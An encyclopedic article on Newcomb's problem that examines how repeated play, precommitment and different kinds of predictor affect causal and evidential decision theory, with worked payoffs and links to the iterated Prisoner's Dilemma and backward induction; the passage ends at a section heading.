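# Repeated play and commitment in Newcomb's problem and other predictor problems

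## The single choice and what it assumes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". It is the best-known predictor problem, a decision in which someone predicts your choice and sets the payoffs based on that prediction before you choose. In the usual version, you face the decision once. In real life, people choose repeatedly, others observe their choices, and some people commit to a choice in advance. Whether repetition, observation or commitment weakens the puzzle depends on what the single-choice version assumes.

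Nozick restated the problem in 1974, in comments on readers' letters that the *Scientific American* columnist Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A Being has already correctly predicted many of your choices, and many other people's choices in this very situation. You have enormous confidence in it. There are two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the Being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The Being also leaves that box empty if it expects you to let a coin or some other random event decide. You know all this, and the Being knows that you know. It makes its prediction, fills the box or doesn't, and then you choose. Taking only the uncertain box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, by Schmidtz and Wright, points out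 that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original. Schmidtz and Wright make the $1,000 visible, as many writers do, because this simplifies the telling without changing the problem's structure.

Write r for the small sure prize and R for the large one that depends on the prediction.

| | The opaque box holds R | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | R = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | R + r = $1,001,000 | r = $1,000 |

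Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 wanted to take one box and 37 wanted both. Five recommended cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor could exist. People who write to a magazine are not a representative sample, but both answers clearly have sincere defenders.

### Two ways to value the same act

Two-boxing pays exactly r more than one-boxing in both columns of the table. In decision theory, one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates here.

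Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says CDT is distinctive because it takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. Suppose you think the opaque box holds the million with probability q. Nothing you do now can alter its contents, so q is the same whichever act you consider. One-boxing is worth qR and two-boxing is worth qR + r. Two-boxing is worth r more for every value of q, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need to know how good the predictor is. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) drew the same conclusion in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, writing that he would take the thousand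 "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. The weights are now probabilities given the act. In the notation of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, each outcome's value is multiplied by p(S|A), the probability of the state S given that you choose A. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of chooser. Then:

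- One-boxing is worth pR + (1 − p) × 0 = pR.
- Two-boxing is worth (1 − p)(R + r) + pr = (1 − p)R + r.

One-boxing comes out ahead when pR > (1 − p)R + r, which rearranges to p > 1/2 + r/(2R). With Nozick's amounts the threshold is 0.5005. At the 90 percent accuracy that Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. At 51 percent the figures are $510,000 and $491,000, so a predictor hardly better than a coin is enough to set the two theories against each other. Lewis gave the condition in a slightly more general form, in which only the average of two accuracies matters. A predictor who recognised 45 percent of one-boxers and 60 percent of two-boxers would still do. (All of these figures treat value as proportional to money. If extra dollars matter less to you once you are rich, the threshold rises somewhat.)

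The calculation needs the probability that the predictor forecast an act, given that you perform it. A track record of "accuracy" might instead give the share of the predictor's forecasts that came true, and Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with showing that one number does not determine the other. If the predictor expects 10 of 1,000 people to one-box and 990 to two-box, and 90 percent of each group do as expected, then 108 people one-box, but only 9 of them find a million dollars. A one-boxer who took "90 percent accurate" to mean a 90 percent chance of the million would be badly wrong. EDT still favours one box in this example, at about $83,000 against $2,100, but by a far smaller margin than one would expect from the 90 percent figure.

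Nozick argued against simply choosing the option with the larger expected value by telling a story about a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene that caused it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father is but has no influence on it. Two-boxers think that the choice of boxes is likewise evidence about whether the million is there but has no influence on whether it is.

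That parallel doesn't settle the argument, as Nozick himself warned. He argued that anyone who uses a clear case to settle a hard one must also explain why the hard one is less clear. He asked the same of one-boxers, including a reader who called the situation equivalent to one in which the human moves first and in the open. One-boxers also can't win by pointing out that two-boxers end up poor, because two-boxers expect to leave with $1,000 and think taking both boxes is right anyway. Some of Gardner's correspondents openly regretted that rational people would do worse here than irrational ones. The two sides can therefore agree on every forecast and payoff and still disagree about what to do.

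### Two claims inside one assumption

The case for two-boxing leans on the thought that the die is cast. Two separate claims are packed into that thought:

- The settled-box claim: your present choice cannot causally affect what is in the box in front of you.
- The no-later-effects claim: your present choice affects nothing else you care about, such as later boxes or your reputation.

Lewis made it part of the definition of the problem that the choice does not affect what is in the box. He noted that the forecast could come during the choice or even afterwards, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Putting the forecast first is just a good way to ensure this.

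A few of Gardner's readers disputed the claim that the box's contents are already settled when you choose. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist, suggested that the box might be like the electron in the two-slit experiment, in no definite state until someone opens it. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. This doesn't seem to change your decision, yet that person has been looking at either a million dollars or an empty box the whole time. Other readers were willing to reconsider whether causes must come before their effects. Lewis thought everyone agreed that the prediction should be causally independent of the choice, and most of the later debate keeps that assumption.

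The claim that the choice has no later effects gets much less attention, probably because the story describes one choice and nothing after it. Lewis's reason for taking the thousand is that he ends up a thousand dollars better off than if he had declined it. That is true of the money in the boxes, but it is a reason to take both boxes, all things considered, only if the choice has no later effects.

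Let L1 be the expected value of everything you care about after this round if you one-box, and L2 the same if you two-box, counting only what your act causes. One-boxing is worth qR + L1 and two-boxing is worth qR + r + L2. The settled-box claim lets the qR terms cancel, so two-boxing is better exactly when L1 − L2 is less than r. An agent who cares only about the contents of these two boxes can set L1 and L2 to zero and needs no further assumption. Everyone else needs the no-later-effects claim, or at least some assurance that the later gains from one-boxing come to less than $1,000.

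Suppose an employer is watching and will pay a $5,000 bonus to anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind. The contents of the opaque box are still fixed. A causal decision theorist now takes only the opaque box, without giving up any part of her theory, because doing so causes a gain of $5,000 at a cost of $1,000.

### Wishing one had committed earlier

Precommitment means binding yourself in advance to an act you might not otherwise choose when the time comes. Suppose that, before the Being examines you, you sign a contract to pay a stranger $5,000 if you ever take both boxes. When you choose, two-boxing leaves you $4,000 worse off than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box holds. You will therefore one-box, and a competent Being will expect you to.

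Two-boxers have an ordinary causal reason to sign such a contract. The Being has not yet made its forecast when they sign, so signing can influence the forecast and, through it, the contents of the box. If the Being's accuracy is p, signing is worth pR and staying unbound is worth (1 − p)R + r. These figures match the earlier evidential ones, but here the probabilities measure a causal effect. Signing after the forecast is worthless. A two-boxer can therefore take both boxes, find $1,000, and consistently wish she had signed before the forecast, because failing to sign and taking both boxes are different acts with different effects.

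Several of Gardner's correspondents saw that timing matters in this way. If the Being made its prediction after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box. If it made the prediction earlier, they would take both. In the first case, some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take the thousand too, but Nozick remarked that this gave the predictor too little credit. John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* on the blog Crooked Timber, moved the commitment even earlier. He argued that if there is a decent chance of meeting such a being, he should cultivate a disposition to one-box before it turns up. At his illustrative odds of one in ten, the disposition is worth about $100,000. The argument is sound, but the disposition's value depends on the odds, and at one in a billion it is worth only a tenth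 of a cent.

The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026) formalizes the distinction in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. His causal diagram of Newcomb's problem has an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory but none from her act, because a person's way of deciding might affect her eye movements, body language or neural activity, which the predictor might pick up on. He then asks how people would fare if a policy-maker could install one theory across a population. Let Δ be how much installing CDT rather than EDT raises the chance that the Being predicts two-boxing. CDT agents gain r from the extra box but lose an average of RΔ because the opaque box is empty more often, so they do better on average only if Δ is less than r/R. With the standard amounts, r/R is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

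A convinced two-boxer can accept this result, because it compares decision procedures that someone installs before the forecast, while she is asking what to do after it. Functional decision theory (FDT) is one attempt to give both questions the same answer. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

### How the predictor does it

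None of the sums so far depends on how the predictor works, but three kinds of predictor are worth distinguishing. A record-based predictor forecasts from your past choices, like a café owner who starts on your usual order when you walk in because you have asked for it ten mornings running. A disposition-reading predictor examines how you decide by looking at your character, brain or program. For example, Nozick suggested that the Being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain. A simulating predictor runs a copy of your reasoning. Lewis described making a replica of himself, putting it in a replica of his predicament, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be flesh and blood, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be a rather bad replica, because the accuracy threshold is so low.

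A long history of play doesn't by itself show whether the predictor relies on past choices. In the philosopher John Leslie's version (1991), the chooser has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and a "Professor Laplace" has been right every time. Nobody could do that by studying past choices, because a predictor who relied on them would be right only about half the time against a fair coin, however many rounds had been played.

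### The Prisoner's Dilemma and choices in series

Much of the thinking about repeated choice comes from a related problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the prison story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, the police hold two partners in crime and offer each the chance to testify against the other. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the silent partner gets a long sentence. If both testify, both get medium sentences, and if neither does, both get short ones.

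Lewis rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's money. Each player may take $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines to take the thousand. Both therefore get a million if both decline, and $1,000 if both take it. For each player, the other serves as the predictor, though perhaps a poor one, and Lewis concluded that the two puzzles are the same. He also used this to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to learn from, since he thought Prisoner's Dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". Schmidtz and Wright do not go as far as claiming that the two problems are equivalent.

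In a repeated game, the discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that you give to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, $1,000 one round away counts as $900 now, and $1,000 two rounds away counts as $810.

Backward induction solves a sequence of choices by settling the last one first and working back to the start. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with a game of exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so two rational players both defect. Each knows the other will defect then whatever happens in round 99, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Real players don't seem to play this way. The game theorist Howard Raiffa reported informal experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to around 1951, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored"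 subjects followed the argument. Informal trials are weak evidence, and they bear more on how people play than on how they should.

When the players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other, the causal facts change. Schmidtz and Wright observe that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, your cooperation in one round may bring about your partner's cooperation in the next. A causal reasoner then has good reason to cooperate, as long as her partner is cooperating and would answer defection with defection. Similarly, if the Being returns next week and has noted what you did, this week's choice may affect what goes into next week's box, even though this week's box is already settled. Repetition therefore threatens the assumption that the choice has no later effects, which raises the question of how much of Newcomb's problem remains.

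## What another round changes, by kind of predictor

When a causal decision theorist will face the boxes again next week, the contents of today's opaque box still don't affect her comparison, and leaving the transparent box still costs her r. But she now also has to work out how much this week's choice changes her chance of finding a million next week and the week after that. That effect varies greatly between predictors, and for some it is zero.

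### The rule for later rounds

Let Δₖ be the amount by which one-boxing now, rather than two-boxing, raises the chance that the opaque box is full k rounds from now. This is a causal quantity. It compares what would happen to that later box if she took one box today with what would happen if she took both, holding her own later choices fixed. A payoff k rounds away counts for δᵏ of its face value, so the later gain from one-boxing is

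R × (δΔ₁ + δ²Δ₂ + δ³Δ₃ + …).

CDT recommends one-boxing when this exceeds r. For someone who cares only about the money in the boxes, it is the same quantity as L1 − L2 in the single case with later effects. The discounted Δs must add up to more than r/R, which is 0.001 with the standard amounts.

The discount factor can also include doubt about whether there will be another round. If she weights next week's money at 98 percent of today's and thinks there is an even chance that the predictor comes back, her δ is 0.49.

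The rule doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. A predictor with a perfect record may have made all its forecasts long ago, in which case she can't influence any of them, while a mediocre one may respond strongly to her last choice.

### Three predictors

| Predictor | Effect of one choice on later boxes | CDT one-boxes when |
|---|---|---|
| Copies your last choice | Δ₁ = 1, the rest are 0 | δ > 0.001 |
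| Scanned you once, before round one | Every Δₖ = 0 | Never |
| Re-reads a character shaped by habit before each round | Δ₁ = 0.002, the rest are 0 | δ > 0.5 |

The copying predictor is the simplest record-based predictor. This week's choice fixes next week's box and no later one, so only Δ₁ matters. The bar of 0.001 is so low that someone who discounts money by 5 percent a year would one-box unless the rounds were more than about 135 years apart. Someone who doesn't discount would one-box as long as the chance of another round was better than one in a thousand.

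The copying can also be very inaccurate. If the forecast matches your last choice with probability a and is the opposite otherwise, then Δ₁ = 2a − 1, and CDT recommends one-boxing when a > 1/2 + r/(2δR). Without discounting, that threshold is 0.5005, the same accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing in the single case. The thresholds match because one-boxing here causes the next box's chance of being full to rise by 2a − 1, while one-boxing in the single case is evidence that raises the probability of a full box by 2p − 1, where p is the predictor's accuracy.

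A predictor with a longer memory lets a causal decision theorist sometimes take both boxes without causing a later box to be empty. Suppose it predicts whichever choice she made most often in the last three rounds. She can then take one box twice, take both once, and repeat. She one-boxes in two of any three consecutive rounds, so the opaque box is always full, and she collects an extra $1,000 every third round. CDT recommends one-boxing only in the rounds where her choice would change a later prediction.

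If the predictor instead goes by the share of one-boxing in a player's whole history, each choice counts for less as the history grows. By round 10,000, one more choice shifts each of the next few forecasts by about 0.0001. With δ = 0.9 and no known final round, that shift is worth a little under $900 to her, so she takes the $1,000 that she would have left earlier in the same game.

Repetition gives her no reason to one-box against a predictor that scanned her only once. The sum of later gains from one-boxing now is zero, however many rounds there are and however much she cares about the future. She two-boxes every time and, if the scan was accurate, gets $1,000 each round.

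Playing several rounds against the scanner can change what an *evidential* decision theorist does, though, because she sees inside the boxes as she goes. Suppose the scanner forecast only her first choice and filled all ten boxes to match. She one-boxes in round one, since this is good evidence that every box holds a million, and she finds the million. She now knows that the other nine boxes are full too. Her later choices have no effect on those boxes and are no longer evidence about them, so EDT recommends taking both boxes from round two onwards, and she leaves with $10,009,000.

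### Habits and Mackie's seer

The habit-reading predictor is probably the most realistic of the three. It examines your character again before each round, and your choices shape your character a little. In the table, one-boxing once raises the chance of a full box next time by 0.2 percentage points. That increase is worth $2,000 in the next round, so it outweighs the $1,000 you give up now if δ is above 0.5.

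The 0.002 is an invented figure, and CDT's recommendation is sensitive both to its size and to how long the shift lasts. Suppose nine tenths of the shift survives each round and the game has no fixed end. The discounted sum becomes 0.002δ/(1 − 0.9δ), and CDT recommends one-boxing whenever δ is above about 0.345. At δ = 0.9 the later gain is roughly $9,500. A shift of 0.0005 would be too small to justify one-boxing at any δ if it affected only the next forecast, but here it is enough when δ is above about 0.714.

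Habits complicate the rule in another way, because they affect your later choices as well as the predictor's forecasts. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn argues that the standard account of strategies is too narrow, and that practical deliberation has to compare the possible future decision situations themselves. He lists the iterated Newcomb's problem as one application. Your choice this week may help determine whether you find it easy or agonising to leave the $1,000 behind next week, and those are different decision situations.

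In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), J. L. Mackie considered possible explanations for the predictor's success and what a player should do under each. If the game repeats and the predictor learns from one round to forecast the next, Mackie thought it clearly reasonable to one-box. Two-boxing then causes the player to lose money in later rounds, so one-boxers and two-boxers have no reason to disagree.

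A seer who reads character is a harder case. If the seer is infallible, a player who can still shape his character before the reading should make himself a one-boxer. If the player can systematically fool the seer, Mackie thought the best character would be one that did so. The player should look like someone who takes only the closed box, perhaps even intending to at first, and then change his mind at the last minute. In repeated play, he must seem "a reformed character" at the start of each game despite his earlier lapses, and then give in to temptation again.

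This seems unlikely to work for long. It requires a seer who studies the player's present character and ignores the record, because anyone who looked at the record would stop believing in the reform after a few relapses. Each successful deception is also a wrong forecast, so a player who keeps winning this way is destroying the track record that gave him a reason to take the seer seriously. Mackie concluded that the paradoxical situation, as its inventors intended it, "simply cannot occur", a line that *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes with approval. The rule for later rounds doesn't depend on whether Mackie was right, since it requires only an estimate of how much one choice affects later boxes.

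Mackie also cut the large prize to $10,000, on the ground that it is hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse. The smaller prize greatly weakens the case for one-boxing in repeated play, since much of that case in the usual story comes from the size of the million. The ratio r/R rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so the copying predictor now induces one-boxing only when δ is above 0.1. If a habit-reader's next forecast shifts by 0.002 and its later forecasts don't shift, CDT recommends two-boxing at any discount factor, because the later gain is at most $20.

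### Ten rounds with a known end

Suppose the player knows there are exactly ten rounds and weights them equally (δ = 1). The predictor always predicts that she will repeat her previous choice. She has no previous choice in round one, so assume the opaque box is full in that round.

She can work this out by backward induction. In round ten there are no later boxes to protect, so she takes both. In round nine, taking both would gain her $1,000 but leave the box empty in round ten, which costs her $1,000,000. Her plan to two-box in round ten doesn't change this, because the predictor will look only at what she did in round nine. She therefore one-boxes in round nine and, by the same comparison, in every earlier round. Over the ten rounds she collects 9 × $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 = $10,001,000.

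This closely parallels a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of doing whatever the other player did last time. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* works through a version with 100 rounds. In each round, both players get $10 if they both cooperate and $5 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Against tit-for-tat, defecting throughout earns $510, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns $1,005.

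The next predictor, which replaces the copier, forecasts each round just before it happens. It uses everything it can learn about her, including her choices so far, and it is always right. Like her, it knows that round ten is the last.

In round ten she takes both boxes, whatever has happened before. The predictor foresees this, so the box in round ten is empty regardless of her choice in round nine. She therefore takes both boxes in round nine as well. The predictor foresees that too, so the box in round nine is empty regardless of her choice in round eight, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. The box is empty in every round, and she leaves with $10,000. A player who steadily one-boxes, and whom the predictor recognises as a one-boxer, leaves with $10,000,000.

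| Player | Against the copying predictor | Against the foreseeing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | $10,001,000 | $10,000 |
| One-boxes every time | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Two-boxes every time | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

### Why one game unravels and the other doesn't

A causal decision theorist will take both boxes in round ten, the last round, whatever she does in round nine, so nothing she does in round nine can change an accurate forecast of round ten. Since one-boxing in round nine can't affect what is in the last box, she has no reason to do it, and the same argument then applies to round eight and each earlier round.

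The copier predicts that the player will repeat her last choice, even when that choice doesn't affect her next one. This method is less intelligent but more useful to her. In the ten-round game, the copier is wrong only in round ten, when it predicts that she will one-box and she two-boxes. She has a reason to one-box in round nine because doing so causes that mistake. A smarter predictor would not make the mistake, and she would end up about ten million dollars poorer.

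The copier is right in nine rounds out of ten here, and it would be right 99.9 percent of the time in a game of 1,000 rounds against the same sort of player. A player who knows only that the predictor has an excellent record may therefore be unable to tell whether she is facing the copier or the other predictor, although one game is worth about a thousand times as much to her as the other.

She might also face a mix of the two, in which the predictor foresees her coming choice with probability f before each round and otherwise copies her last one. One-boxing in round nine then raises the chance of a full box in round ten by 1 − f, since it helps only when the predictor copies. It is worth doing when (1 − f)R exceeds r, or when f is below 0.999. The same condition applies in every earlier round.

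Her best plan changes abruptly once the predictor foresees her choice often enough. If it does so 99.8 percent of the time, she one-boxes nine times and expects about $9,003,000. At 99.95 percent, she two-boxes throughout and expects about $10,500 (still assuming that the first box is full when the predictor has nothing to copy and doesn't foresee her choice). With Mackie's prize of $10,000, the change comes at a much lower value, f = 0.9. So with the usual million, unravelling happens only if the predictor almost never falls back on the record, and it is a mistake to treat it as the normal outcome of any repeated game with a known end.

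### Is the $10,000 a mark against CDT?

A difference of nearly ten million dollars looks bad for CDT. In a single round, two-boxers can answer that the opaque box was empty, so one-boxing would have left them with nothing. That answer is harder to defend over ten rounds.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz's discussion of the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, starts from a principle that supports two-boxing. The principle rules out any act that you know will leave you poorer than a specific alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever motivates this principle also motivates an analogous one for sequences of choices. If he is right, a two-boxer can't just defend each choice separately. She must also show that she didn't know the whole series of ten choices would leave her poorer than a specific alternative series.

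If the predictor scanned her only once, the two-boxer can reply that all ten opaque boxes were empty before she started, so one-boxing every time would have brought her $0 instead of $10,000. If the predictor forecasts each round as it comes, her defence depends on how her early choices would have affected her later ones. If one-boxing for nine rounds would have led her to one-box in the tenth, her choices cost her millions. If she would have taken both boxes in the tenth round regardless, she could never really have one-boxed in all ten, and it is unfair to compare her with someone who did. A thoroughgoing causal decision theorist who knows that she is one will expect to take both boxes at the end whatever she did earlier. Some readers will feel that this defence only shifts the complaint from her choices to the disposition behind them.

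Schwarz holds that in a "true" Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better for you when everything you want is taken into account, so you ought to defect in every round of a repeated game, with no need for backward induction. If cooperating now would bring you more money later, and total money is what you want, then you were never in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. The entries in the table were dollars for one round and should not have been called utilities.

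A round against the copier has the same sums in the boxes as Newcomb's problem, but for a player who wants the largest total it is a trade of $1,000 today for a million next week. A round against the one-time scanner keeps the full structure of Newcomb's problem, and so does round ten against either predictor. An earlier round keeps it only if the player's choice in that round can't affect the later boxes.

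### Doubts about reasoning backwards

The argument that all ten boxes would be empty belongs to a large family of paradoxical arguments that Sorensen (1999) describes in *Infinite “Backward” Induction Arguments*. The surprise test is a familiar example. A teacher announces a test next week on a day the pupils won't expect. The pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday night they would expect it. They then rule out Thursday for the same reason, and so on back to Monday. The teacher gives the test on Wednesday and surprises everybody. This resemblance is a reason to check the steps of the ten-box argument closely, though it doesn't show that any particular step is wrong.

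One suspicious step in the backward-induction argument concerns what players would believe after seeing a move the argument rules out. Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, describes critics who ask whether ideally rational players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would still expect defection in the last round if they had been cooperating all along. The critics say they might not, because someone who has watched you cooperate for eight rounds, which a rational player supposedly never does, may reasonably wonder whether you will defect at the end.

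Sobel thinks the critics avoid the paradoxical conclusion only because they read the assumptions in the indicative, as claims about how rational and well informed the players in fact are. He reads them in the subjunctive, as claims also about what *would* hold, including after moves that never happen, and on that reading the conclusion returns. He stresses that it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

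The unravelling argument is stronger for an accurate disposition-reading predictor than in the Prisoner's Dilemma it comes from, because the critics' doubt applies less to such a predictor. A human opponent or a record-based predictor has to infer your last move from your earlier ones, and eight surprising rounds could change that inference. A predictor that reads your brain before round ten can detect that you know this is the last round and that you follow CDT, so it doesn't need to infer anything from the record.

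In round nine, the player must have some view about what she herself will do in round ten. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued that backward induction relies on the players' believing that they will be rational in later rounds, and that nothing justifies this belief. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) rebuilds the argument on the weaker assumption that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. A player who decides to defect in the last round is justified in presuming that she will carry out that decision, until something overturns the presumption. In this version, two initially rational players would decide at the outset to defect throughout.

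This seems about right for a convinced two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. She can plan round nine on the assumption that she will take both boxes in round ten, even without proof, because she has decided to and has no particular reason to think she won't follow through. She would have such a reason if she had noticed herself growing attached to one-boxing over the previous eight rounds.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

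Few people know which round of a repeated game will be the last, and game theorists have long held that this uncertainty makes cooperation possible. According to the Folk Theorem, if a Prisoner's Dilemma repeats an indefinite number of times and the players care enough about the future, they can sustain cooperation by answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that this dismissed backward induction too quickly. In the 1980s, writing on behalf of Hobbes's "Foole", who sees no advantage in cooperating, he argued that the players need to know only a definite upper limit on the number of rounds, not the exact number. Suppose everyone knows that a game against the foreseeing predictor will never go beyond 1,000 rounds, though it may well stop sooner. If round 1,000 came, the player would know it was the last and take both boxes.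 The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty. Another round might follow round 999, but she can do nothing to get that round's box filled, so she takes both boxes in round 999 too. The argument then runs back to round one as before. If Kavka is right, unravelling threatens a great many real relationships, because human lifespans are limited.

Magnus Jiborn and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Reconsidering the Foole's Rejoinder* (2003), questioned whether anyone has the kind of knowledge Kavka needs. They argued that a known upper limit sounds plausible only until someone states it precisely enough for the argument to work. For example, you may be sure that you will never buy 100,000 coffees from the same café. For the induction to start, though, you would have to be able to name a particular coffee that you would be certain was your last if you ever got that far. If you had just bought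 coffee number 99,999, you would more likely conclude that your estimate had been too low.

Jiborn and Rabinowicz's paper is best read as a criticism of how Kavka reached the conclusion that backward induction still applies when the length is uncertain. They reformulated the argument on weaker assumptions that they found more plausible, so their paper does not prove that uncertainty makes cooperation safe.

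Even without backward induction, uncertainty about the last round doesn't guarantee one-boxing against an accurate predictor. It can give a player a causal reason to one-box, however, if her later choices depend on her present one. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, and that this is the only reason to discount, so δ = 0.9. A player plans to one-box until she first two-boxes, and to two-box in every round after that. Her present choice then changes her later choices, and so changes accurate forecasts of them. If she keeps one-boxing, her later boxes are worth $9,000,000 in expectation. If she two-boxes, she gets an extra $1,000 now and $1,000 in each later round, worth $10,000 altogether in expectation, but every later opaque box is empty. She therefore has an ordinary causal reason to keep one-boxing, as she would for any δ above 0.001.

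But suppose someone expects to two-box in every later round, whatever she does today. One-boxing today would then change neither her later choices nor an accurate predictor's forecasts of them. She therefore takes both boxes, and her later self does so for the same reason. Two-boxing sustains itself, just as one-boxing does. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2004) proposes that one-boxers have the right answer to an indefinitely repeated game and two-boxers to a single one. Because both patterns are equilibria, an indefinite future makes it possible for a causal decision theorist to one-box against an accurate forecaster, but whether she does depends on what she expects of her own later choices.

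## The view that repetition explains the disagreement

If a causal decision theorist can have good reason to one-box when play goes on indefinitely, one-boxers and two-boxers may be answering different questions. Schmidt-Petri argues that they are. He holds that Nozick's set-up is ambiguous between a single encounter, where two-boxing is right, and an encounter that repeats indefinitely, where one-boxing is right. He thinks both answers seem plausible because each is correct on one reading.

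A reader could easily assume that more rounds will follow, because Nozick's Being has a long history of correct forecasts, many of them about you, and people usually expect further dealings with someone they have dealt with many times before. But only future rounds, not past ones, can give you a causal reason to leave the $1,000, and Nozick doesn't mention any. If his readers are imagining different situations, they must be making different assumptions about what happens afterward.

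Schmidt-Petri starts from Lewis's claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same, with one-boxing corresponding to cooperation. He applies what game theorists know about single and repeated dilemmas to Newcomb's problem, and he uses the dilemma's symmetry to explain why the predictor is so often right. His argument therefore works only if the two problems are similar enough for results about the Prisoner's Dilemma to hold for Newcomb's problem.

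### From two boxes to two prisoners

With Newcomb's money, the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this:

| | Your partner leaves the $1,000 | Your partner takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | You each get $1,000,000 | You get $0, your partner gets $1,001,000 |
| You take the $1,000 | You get $1,001,000, your partner gets $0 | You each get $1,000 |

If you ignore your partner's payoffs, the table is the same as the one for Newcomb's problem. A partner who leaves the $1,000 corresponds to a full opaque box.

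Lewis gets from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma by removing details he considers inessential. The puzzles differ only in what the million depends on. In Newcomb's problem, it depends on a prediction that you will leave the $1,000. Lewis argues that nobody has to make this prediction, as long as some process takes place whose result could justify it. A computer could then use that result to trigger the payment. Watching a replica of you would be such a process, and another person in your position is a kind of replica. So a million that depends on your partner's choice is a special case of a million that depends on a potential prediction of your choice.

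This argument works if your choice is good enough evidence about your partner's. Lewis accepted that it might not be, because your partner might be too unlike you or you might both tend to choose at random. In that case EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $1,000, though Lewis was willing to call even this "non-problem" a version of Newcomb's problem.

However, Lewis compared one person's decision with another's. The comparison doesn't involve your partner's payoffs, and in his most general version there may be no partner, just a computer and a machine full of money. Results about repeated games depend on what both sides stand to gain and how each responds to the other, so Schmidt-Petri needs a closer parallel than the one Lewis established.

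### When permanent punishment is enough

Suppose for now that the parallel holds. You and your partner both leave the $1,000 in every round until one of you takes it, and then you both take it in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

If you keep cooperating, you get R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If you take the $1,000 today, you get R + r now and r in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

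R/(1 − δ) ≥ R + r + δr/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling leaves δR ≥ r, so you need δ ≥ r/R. With the standard amounts, r/R is 0.001.

The result is simple because defecting brings you an extra $1,000 in every round from today and costs you a million in every round from tomorrow. Both amounts stay the same from round to round, and the losses start one round later, so you only need to compare r with δR. This is also why the threshold matches the one for the predictor that copies your last choice.

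Few Prisoner's Dilemmas are this favourable to cooperation. With the payoffs of $15, $10, $5 and nothing in Schwarz's version, the same reasoning requires a δ of at least 0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example with the same threshold. Below that threshold, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own.

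The threat behind the grim trigger is credible because carrying it out isn't against your interest or your partner's. Once you expect your partner to take the $1,000 in every round, your best response is to take it yourself.

The game doesn't have to be endless either. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible in a finite game if the players fall just short of common knowledge of its length. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The result helps Schmidt-Petri because real people rarely have common knowledge of when their dealings will stop.

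### Too many equilibria

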